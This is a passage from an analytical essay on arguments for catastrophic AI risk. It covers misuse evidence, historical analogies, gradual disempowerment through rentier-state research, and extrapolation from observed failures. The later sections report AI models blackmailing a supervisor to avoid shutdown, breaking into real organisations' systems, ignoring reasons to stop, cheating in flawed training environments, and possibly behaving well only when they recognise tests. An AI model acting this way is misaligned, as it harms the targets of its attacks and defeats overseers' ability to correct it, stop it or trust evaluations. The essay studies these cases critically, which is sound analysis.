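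AI has made less obvious difference to propaganda. It makes text easier to produce, but propaganda works only if people read and believe it. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that its tools didn't seem to have won any of them a much larger audience. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* counted AI manipulation of elections among the widely predicted dangers that had not materialised.

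Biological weapons could do far more damage than either, and the evidence about them comes from experiments. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, ran one of these experiments, and Active Site ran another, a trial in a real laboratory.

| Experiment | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Written answers by 100 biologists and students, half of whom had GPT-4 as well as the internet | AI raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
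| SecureBio, April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 and expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions | 43.8% correct for o3, 22.1% for the experts |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Written plans by people with Claude Opus 4 or with only the internet | Average score of 63% with Claude, 25% without |
| Active Site, summer 2025 | Practical work by 153 novices with AI or with only the internet | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

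AI clearly became more useful on paper between 2024 and 2025, but it didn't get novices through the practical work. This fits the earlier case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money, trained scientists and the intent to kill. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that materials, equipment and hands-on skill remain obstacles, and that governments can strengthen these obstacles now, for example by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

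*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) calls biological attack the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI and says that the best models already give meaningful help. The experiments show such help with knowledge and planning, but they can't settle whether it extends to weapons, because the models in the table are now old and the laboratory trial tested novices. A trained biologist with bad intentions has more of the practical skill and might gain more from good advice.

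Whether misuse leads to disaster also depends on what defenders do with the same tools. Programs that find software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early years of the internet were painful, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and they don't expect a smooth transition this time. Hospitals, schools and power grids are especially exposed.

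Dynamite gave small groups a new power to kill in the nineteenth century, and governments responded with more policing and surveillance. A pathogen or a computer worm, unlike a stick of dynamite, can keep spreading after its maker has lost control of it, which leaves less room to learn from the first mistake. These examples support the serious-harm claim. They do not support the claim that people will lose the ability to correct AI systems, because in these cases someone is successfully directing the systems.

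### Conquered peoples and displaced species

Many people who worry about AI compare humanity's future to the conquest of the Aztecs and Incas. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro used 168 men to capture the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. The conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel, horses and guns, they arrived after a civil war, and European diseases killed a large part of the population.

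This comparison fails for the same reason as the one with the Neanderthals, since the Incas hadn't designed the Spaniards and couldn't switch them off. Pizarro's men also arrived wanting gold and land. Anyone who says that AI will treat people as the Spaniards treated the Incas has to explain why AI would have similar goals, which requires the premises about goals that this argument was supposed to avoid.

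Part of the history still applies to AI. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities, who saw the Spanish as a way to defeat an old enemy. They won, and within a few generations their descendants were living in a Spanish colony. Companies and governments may similarly hand power to AI to beat a rival, without agreeing to everything that follows. We can't infer from this example whether they could take that power back.

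Conquest also shows what people do to one another when only one side has a new power. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost fewer than 50 men. This battle is closer to Flint's argument than the story of the Incas, since the killing didn't depend on the weapons having goals of their own. A government with much better AI than its neighbours or its own citizens might be as hard to resist.

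The comparison with displaced species has a similar weakness. People have driven many species to extinction without hating them, usually by taking over the land where they lived. This would happen to us only if an AI had a use for our resources and too little reason to leave them alone, which again depends on its goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the assumption behind the species comparison, that species can be ranked by intelligence and AI will rise above us. They say the important thing is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Human biology has barely changed since the Stone Age, but people can now alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that intelligence may be hard to compare in close cases, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.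 Both points can be true. The point about tools weakens the species comparison more than it weakens Flint's argument that better tools make people powerful enough to endanger themselves.

### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor read the history differently in "AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity. They see AI as a tool whose effects will arrive over decades and that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call this the median outcome but don't attach probabilities to it, in keeping with their doubts about such figures.

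*Lab vs. Life* describes four stages that a new technology goes through. Researchers invent a method (invention), companies turn it into products (innovation), people start using the products (adoption), and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them (diffusion). Each stage has its own speed limits. Self-driving cars took about two decades, for example, because developers had to make them safe enough for one kind of road before they could collect data on the next.

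Electricity is the main precedent. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, according to the economist Paul David's figures in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Factories took roughly forty years from the start of the electrical age to become half electrified. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Steam was slow too. The historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), found that it affected British growth only after 1830.

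Early figures seemed to show that AI was also spreading slowly. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but according to Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that a slow spread gives people time to add safeguards. AI companies can make a system more capable, but other people decide what to connect it to. Those people can limit its access, monitor it, make its actions reversible and build in automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery.

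The AI Futures Project objects that cautious organisations don't set the pace. Few hospitals had adopted AI to predict sepsis, and one widely used tool missed two thirds of cases. But 76% of doctors in one survey were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. The groups that matter most in the project's forecasts are AI companies, governments and armed forces, which may adopt AI much faster than factories adopted motors.

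*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects electricity as a precedent because electricity never did anyone's thinking. Asking why electricity spread slowly is more productive than trading precedents, which could go on for ever. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories, and a company that wants AI to run its operations may face something similar, but a doctor or a criminal who opens a chat window doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their 2026 essay that attackers can do harm without slow organisational adoption, so their case against misuse leading to disaster rests on good defences rather than slow diffusion.

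### Which predictions held

Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making predictions that could fail, and their prediction about the economy has held up well. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks they underrate the dangers, agreed in 2026 that growth had been average, that US unemployment was below 5%, and that even some jobs that looked easy to automate were growing. But this is a weak test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who expect a transformation also expect a lag, as with electricity, and that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies of this kind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the labour-market data cover two years of a process that has usually taken decades.

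A bolder prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens depends on chance and good forecasters are already near the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reported a projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had made that projection, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this had probably happened. If the best system, Cassi AI's, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

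Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are serious. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, though superforecasters do better in teams. Some systems may also be copying prediction-market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested hundreds of entries on the same benchmark, including the superforecasters' median, and found none that reliably beat the market prices it was given.

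So the prediction still holds, because AI has matched people but not outperformed them, though it holds by a much smaller margin than in 2025. The failure of both people and machines to beat the market may even be a sign of the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor described. Their more general claim, that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real tasks, looks weaker. They attributed the defeat of chess masters to the speed of computers. Speed doesn't explain why AI predicts the shapes of proteins so much better than people did, or why an OpenAI model could disprove a central conjecture in geometry, an early example of many such results.

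They also predicted that AI would be no better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Critics cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually won more people over in debates than human debaters did. But people don't harm their own interests by changing their minds in a debate. Nobody has yet run a fair test of the prediction, and it would be hard to run one ethically.

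Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about control has held up worst. They expected businesses to have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and they thought the risks lay in deployment rather than development. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during development and testing, and Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded that they were too confident about basic precautions.

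Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining claim is that societies adapt. Narayanan's slides describe preparations for catastrophic risk as "on track", but by May 2026 he and Kapoor were calling the US government's efforts underwhelming and had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support. In their account, someone has to fund and organise adaptation. Factory owners could take forty years to learn how to use electricity, but by their own estimate, hospitals and power grids have at most a few months before a new capability in the best models appears in ones that anyone can download.

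## The argument from institutions that stop needing people

Governments pay to protect hospitals and power grids partly out of self-interest, because sick workers pay less tax and unfit recruits make poor soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens to that self-interest if AI does the work, funds the state and fights its wars. They think people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI rebelling.

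### The argument in premises

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which condense to this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, military service and attention.
2. AI can replace people in most of these roles, and competition will push organisations to let it.
3. An institution that no longer depends on people has less reason to serve them, and they have fewer ways to make it do so.
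4. People will not find another way to keep or restore their influence.
5. So people may lastingly lose the ability to correct the institutions they live under.

The dependence is easiest to see in a state, which needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. Flint observes that every powerful system today has people as working parts, which implies that those people can also stop it.

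Culture depends on people as makers and audience. A song or a political idea spreads only if somebody likes it enough to pass it on. If AI systems write most of the material and choose what to pass on, ideas can spread without benefiting the people who live with them.

The argument does not require misaligned AI. Suppose a finance ministry asks its AI how to raise more revenue, and the AI correctly answers that data centres bring in more than wages do. The ministry then spends on power lines instead of schools. The AI has done what the ministry asked, but the ministry now has less reason to educate anyone. Trouble in one area can spread to others, for example when companies that grow rich from automation lobby for laws that favour more of it.

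The argument also doesn't need a sudden event, a utility maximiser or a credence, but premise 2 is a forecast that AI will become able to do nearly all the jobs that give people leverage. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool that skilled people operate can reject that premise. However, the process could start before full automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects people's values less well, important work could gradually move away from what people want while humans still nominally do it.

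### States that live on oil

History provides a partial test of premise 3, because some governments already get their money without needing much work from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, after people who live on rents. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy observed that Iran's government could use oil money to expand without taxing its citizens, and so became more independent of them. Later writers summarized the idea as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American colonists' slogan.

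Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. If workers strike or emigrate and total wages fall by a tenth, it loses $6 billion. If most of its revenue came from oil and only $10 billion from wage taxes, it would lose only $1 billion from the same drop in wages. Automated companies could supply most of the revenue instead of oil.

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds strong evidence for the curse in dictatorships. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies concluded that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 1979, states with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic, but after 1979 the states without oil were almost three times as likely to. Ross attributes this change to the 1970s, when most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their oil industries and the money began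 to go to rulers instead of foreign companies. This fits premise 3 well, since the oil was already there and only the rulers' access to the money changed.

In a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, those exposed to taxation monitored their officials more closely, while those who received a windfall did not. This supports a slightly different mechanism from the one Kulveit and colleagues emphasise. People who pay no tax may stop watching their government, whether or not the government still needs them.

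Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the main finding in 2011. Using data going back to 1800, they found that changes in a country's oil wealth didn't affect its level of democracy. Ross, who co-wrote a reply, says the result reverses once the analysis allows the effect to differ after 1980. Other researchers found that a crucial part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis had left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic.

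Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* is harder to answer. They argue that the curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and disappears from the data once they correct for the unusual way those small states survived. They also say that very few studies can separate cause from coincidence. Mexico and Indonesia both produced a lot of oil and became democracies around the end of the last century.

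Most readers of Kulveit and colleagues will want to know what happens to countries that are already democratic, and the findings on this conflict. Some studies reviewed by Ross find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms only poor democracies or ones with weak institutions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out that Norway, Canada and Denmark have remained stable liberal democracies, and that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Windfalls look more harmful below the national level. In Brazil, a 10% rise in money from the central government was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that federal auditors found in town halls.

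Oil money reduces only a government's dependence on taxpayers. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, and even a Gulf monarchy needs soldiers, clerks and electricians, though it can hire many of them abroad. Norwegian democracy has survived the government needing taxpayers less, but we can't infer from this what would happen if the government needed nobody.

### Armies and the vote

Rulers have also needed people to fight. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) offers a theory of how this helped ordinary men. A mass army is effective only if its conscripts are willing to make an effort, so an elite that relies on such an army has to give them something in return.

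Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the idea on countries where some men still couldn't vote. They found 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men in 1,371 country-years (one country observed for one year), and estimated the yearly chance of an extension:

| Army | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

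If these chances stayed the same each year, a country fighting a five-year war with conscripts would have about a 47% chance of extending the vote, against 7% for a country without them. The small difference in peacetime could easily be random. Conscription therefore seems to have done little to extend the vote except when the state needed men to risk their lives.

But the same study found that conscription made no difference to whether dictatorships became democracies or whether democracies suffered coups. Powell's *Institutional Arsenals for Democracy?* examined the aftermath of more than 170 coups and found that conscript armies were more likely than others to oversee a move to democracy. The two results are compatible, since one concerns whether a coup happens and the other what follows it, but together they make a complicated case that citizen soldiers protect democracy.

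Governments may have extended the vote as much because they feared revolution as because they needed people. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and found that one more revolutionary event in a country raised the odds of a suffrage reform in neighbouring countries by 75%. They also found some evidence that war led to reform. AI could weaken the threat of revolution too, if a government had machines to put one down.

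Women's suffrage is the best counterexample. Teele reports in *Women & the Vote* that 44% of the countries that gave women the vote did so gradually, after some men already had it. In these countries, politicians who faced competition supported the reform when they expected women to vote for their party. Economic or military need also played some part, since Britain gave some women the vote in 1918 largely because of their work in the war. But Teele's evidence shows that competition for votes can itself give politicians a reason to share power.

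All this research on voting concerns how people gained rights, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing them. People may need more leverage to gain a right than to keep it. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and many European countries dropped conscription after the Cold War, yet no man lost his vote as a result. Those governments still needed the men as workers and taxpayers, so this too tests the removal of only one kind of dependence. The evidence makes it reasonable to believe that dependence helps protect people, but it doesn't show that their protection would collapse without it.

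### What the labour figures show

A fall in workers' share of income might be an early sign that institutions are starting to need people less. In the United States, that share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that corporate profits rose 9% in the same quarter, and compares the labor share with 63.9% in early 2000.

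Estimates of labour's share of income depend on the measure used. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, and says 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share was below half. The Bureau's series covers businesses outside farming and counts some of what the self-employed earn. Kulveit and colleagues use a third measure, which puts labour's share at around 60%. The apparent fall from their 60% to 49.6% in under two years is largely due to the difference in definitions.

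The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for most of the decline. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the Bureau's series mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so well over half of the fall since 2000 came before useful chatbots existed. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI may be adding to the recent drop, but these figures can't isolate its effect.

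A share of income also doesn't measure leverage. Power grid operators earn a tiny part of national income but could stop most of the economy in an afternoon. The better test is what would happen if people stopped working, which no statistic measures.

Hiring shows AI's effects more directly. Economists at Stanford University reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other jobs since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Rising interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain part of the fall. Two months later the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole, though both findings predate the AI agents of 2026.

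The share of decisions that organisations leave to AI would be the most useful indicator, but it is also the hardest to measure. Statistical agencies ask firms whether they use AI, but it is hard to tell from the answers who makes the decisions. A loan officer who approves every recommendation the software makes is still officially the person deciding. To know whether she has any influence, someone would have to count how often she overrules the software and find out what happens to her when she does.

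### Votes, laws and shares

Pensioners are the obvious counterexample to premise 3. They do little paid work and no military service, yet in most rich democracies politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Votes and laws seem to protect them even though they have no economic leverage.

But pensioners live under institutions that other people still run and pay for. A court can order a government to pay a pension because clerks, police and civil servants will carry out the order, and most of them expect to be old one day. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world where machines do those jobs too. Citizens could still vote, but a government that no longer needed them could ignore the result at little risk to itself. Whether it would do so depends on how people had designed the machines. Engineers could build an automated police force to obey the courts, even against the government. The argument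 doesn't rule this out, but it does give a reason to think that the people in charge might not ask for it.

Ownership also offers protection. Shareholders receive profits without working for the companies they own, and presumably still would if AI ran everything. If everybody owned a share, everybody would have an income and some say. This seems to me the most promising objection, or at least the one that would make the most difference if governments acted on it.

 

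Share ownership is very unequal at present, though, and most people live mainly on wages. Governments could tax the automated companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. Shareholders would depend on the state too, because property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. They may also have to let AI make their business decisions to keep up with rivals, much as AI developers feel unable to slow down alone.

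If the owners do keep control, a few people will have great power and the rest very little. That is an old form of government, and humans would still control AI. The loss-of-control claim would still hold for everyone else, because they could no longer correct the institutions that ran their lives. But those institutions would have human masters, whom their subjects might hope to persuade or outlive.

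### Whether a slow process corrects itself

People usually notice when they are losing something, and a gradual process gives them years to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, and that they leave out the strikes, protest movements and political conflicts that could slow or reverse the process. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door, with people deciding whether to go through it.

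This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is only partly reassuring. Jedlička expects major conflict, and thinks fear of advanced AI could itself disrupt society, as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Resistance also works best while people still have leverage. A general strike is a much weaker threat to an economy that no longer runs on labour. If people wait until the harm is plain, they may no longer be able to correct it.

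People may also not agree that anything is wrong. Each step can bring cheaper goods or quicker services, and a country that refuses may fall behind one that doesn't. But people still have most of their leverage, and record lows in the labour share are reported in the news. Premise 4 is the weakest in the argument because it requires billions of people with votes, jobs and a warning to fail to use them in time. Many people in the past won the vote with less leverage than that.

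### How far the argument reaches

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI is not enough by itself, because a country can depend completely on its electricity grid and still be able to replace the company that runs it.

By that standard, the argument supports a cautious form of the loss-of-control claim, that people *may* lastingly lose the ability to correct their institutions. The research on oil and armies makes the mechanism credible, and nobody has shown that votes, laws and ownership would be enough to preserve that ability once institutions stop needing people. The argument has little bearing on the serious-harm claim, which concerns accidents and misuse, because people could lose this ability even if every system worked as intended.

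Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need to live. They think the first could lead to the second, and eventually to extinction, if an economy that no longer served people outbid them for land and energy.

That last step needs more support than the others. Farming makes up about 4% of the world's output. If output grew tenfold and food cost the same as now, feeding everyone would take about 0.4% of it, which a government or a few rich owners could pay out of mild goodwill. For people to starve, competition would have to be so fierce that nobody could spare even that, or the price of land and energy would have to rise enormously while no one with power cared. Either is conceivable, but the extinction claim depends on one of them being probable, and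 the evidence about oil states and conscripts gives no reason to think so.

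## The step from observed failures to catastrophe

Nobody has starved because a machine outbid them for land, and no AI system has escaped human control for good. The evidence for all four arguments concerns smaller failures, and each argument needs something further to reach the loss-of-control claim:

| Argument | What people have observed | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Break-ins that people stopped once they noticed | A failure that people notice too late or can't stop |
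| Organisational | Skipped precautions that companies later corrected | A mistake too big to correct |
| Historical | Nuclear close calls and AI-assisted crime | A new power that its owners can't take back from machines or from one another |
| Institutional | Some rulers who needed their people less and gave them less say | Machines that replace people nearly everywhere, and no other protection |

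To support the extinction claim, someone would also have to show that the loss would be permanent, that it would affect humanity as a whole, and that present methods will probably cause it.

### Thorstad's empirical argument

Thorstad sets out one version of this step in a way that makes the gap easy to see. He begins with an experiment in which Anthropic gave a Claude 4 model some fictional emails. The model could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Someone might argue from such results as follows:

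1. Some of today's leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. So, without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations.
3. So, without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe.

Thorstad expects critics to accept the first two claims. He does not endorse the third, because the shutdown study used a single harmless task, one model accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown, and clearer instructions removed the resistance.

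The incidents of July to October 2026 weaken most of these reasons. Models broke into the systems of real organisations, and several developers and a government body reported similar behaviour. A plain "DO NOT ATTACK" didn't always stop Claude Mythos 5. The point about a single bad model has held up better, since Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions that UK AISI recorded. Anthropic also considers it an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness.

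But those incidents support a slightly different claim, that models sometimes carry on with a harmful task after getting good reasons to stop. None of the models was resisting shutdown, and one of them, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had tried and failed to abort its task.

That claim matters because Thorstad relies on models responding to reasons. His dog will drop something it wants to eat when he asks, and although it sometimes disobeys, he doesn't expect it to eat him. He argues that an AI that cares at all about what people want should likewise prefer to stop when urgently asked to shut down, because the request is evidence that they fear something terrible.

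Anthropic's experiments give this reply mixed support. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its target much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation to do so. The internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but this may have been chance, because it usually kept attacking when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

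So the second claim is better supported than it was when Thorstad wrote, at least if "resist shutdown" is widened to include ignoring reasons to stop. The third still lacks direct evidence because it concerns a situation that nobody has observed or could safely create. Anyone who accepts it is extrapolating.

### Extrapolating without credences

A Bayesian can extrapolate by adjusting a credence. People who reject the Bayesian premise also have at least three ways to make claims about things they haven't seen.

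They may know a mechanism. Galileo pointed out in 1638 that a large structure is weaker for its size than a small one of the same shape. If a builder doubles every dimension of a beam, its volume and weight go up eightfold, but the area of the cross-section that carries the weight goes up only fourfold. Each square centimetre then carries twice the load. Anyone who knows the strength of the material can work out, without building such a beam, the size at which it will collapse under its own weight.

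They may also have measured a trend in the relevant range. If a spring stretches two centimetres for every kilogram up to ten kilograms, it will almost certainly stretch 11 centimetres under 5.5 kilograms. But it might not stretch a metre under 50 kilograms, because at some point the steel deforms permanently.

They may also trust a theory because it passed a test it could have failed. Two popular theories about AI misbehaviour have failed such tests. One was that the models in the shutdown study were trying to survive, and the other was that Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation. The theory that the models were set on finishing their task fits both results better, though it still has to pass tests designed to refute it.

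### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge opened in Washington State in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its main designer, Leon Moisseiff, was one of the leading bridge engineers in the United States. The design relied on a theory that he had helped develop and that engineers had used successfully since the Manhattan Bridge of 1909. According to this theory, a long suspension bridge's own weight does much to keep it steady, so its deck can be lighter and more flexible than people had thought.

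The theory correctly accounted for traffic and the steady push of the wind, but it left out the wind's effect on a deck that is already moving. As a deck twists, it meets the wind at a different angle, and the wind can then twist it further. Above a certain wind speed, each swing gains more energy than the structure can absorb, so the swings grow. This effect hardly matters in a heavy or stiff deck. Tacoma's deck was 853 metres long between the towers and only 12 metres wide, a ratio of 72 to 1. The Golden Gate Bridge has a longer span, but its ratio is 47 to 1, and a deep truss stiffens it.

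Wind wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854. Builders then made bridges stiffer, and the problem went away for so long that later designers felt safe building more flexible ones again.

The investigators didn't need a credence to explain the collapse. Engineers tested models in wind tunnels, and in 1950 they opened a replacement bridge, still in use, with a wider deck and a deep, open truss that lets the wind through.

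The case shows how a long run of successes can mislead people when a force that was too small to notice grows with the design. It doesn't show that larger versions generally fail. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is still standing. Someone who expects larger AI systems to fail in a new way should therefore be able to name the force that grows. One candidate is the ability to recognise a test, which was rare in Mythos 5 and common in later models. A model too weak to recognise a test can't behave well only when tested, but a stronger one might, and a good test record would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

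### The premises that would bridge the gap

For the engineering argument, the missing step comes down to four premises:

- AI systems keep becoming more capable.
- The fault persists as they do.
- Many copies fail together.
- People can't recover from the failure.

The other arguments need only some of these premises. For example, misuse doesn't require a fault in the AI, and institutions could stop needing people even if every system worked perfectly. But all the arguments need some version of the first and last premises.

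### How far the capability trend reaches

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same set, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR explained in January 2026 that this isn't how long a model can work on its own, since models usually finish a task much faster than people do.

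The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked. The growth over a year is:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. If it instead doubled every seven months, as METR estimated earlier, it would reach just under 90 hours by then.

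METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR has always given wide margins of error. In January it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. One reason for the wide margins is that people rarely have time for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection that month, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

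Multiplying task length by the same factor may not raise difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some stretches of progress can be much harder than others even when the line on METR's chart is steady.

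The larger problem is that METR's trend mainly covers tasks that a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from the benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the projected length of tasks completed 80% of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's.

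These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon do everything a company needs. They are less reassuring about break-ins, because breaking into a computer has a clear measure of success, and models are improving fastest at tasks of that kind.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the trend much further. If the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But the trend may not hold that far beyond the observed data. The extrapolation would be more convincing if outsiders could check the proposed mechanism, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but Anthropic removed most of the relevant evidence. For software tasks over the next year or so, the trend alone makes the first premise reasonable.

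### Whether better models misbehave less

The strongest evidence against the second premise is that Anthropic's newest models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated challenges. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models since the Claude 4 series. If the fault keeps shrinking while capability grows, the engineering argument will support a conclusion of serious harm at most, and may not support even that.

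Thorstad gives a reason to expect trained behaviour to carry over to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake, because it has learned something about theft. Similarly, a model trained to honour shutdown requests in many ordinary situations may honour them in an extraordinary one.

But bad habits can spread in the same way. The model that Anthropic trained on flawed environments learned to cheat in them, and it also attacked other systems in simulations. The improvement hasn't been steady. Mythos 5 was more capable than the models before it but reasoned worse about whether it might be doing harm, so another new model could be a step backwards. Some of the improvement may also be due to the newer models' ability to recognise tests.

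The number of incidents can also rise while the rate of misbehaviour falls. If the rate halves in a year while people run ten times as many agents, there will be five times as many incidents. Most of them may be trivial, but a single serious one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Failures that happen all at once

Copies of a model share its flaws, so they can all fail at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each fails on one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, about ten will be down on a typical day, and the other 990 can cover for them. If they all fail on the same day, the average is still ten failures a day, but no copies are left to cover. In July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed within hours because they all ran CrowdStrike's security software and received the same faulty update. The crashes grounded flights and delayed surgeries.

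AI agents have shown some of this behaviour. Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 made the same mistake about the same real company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed more of it, since they learned from one another.

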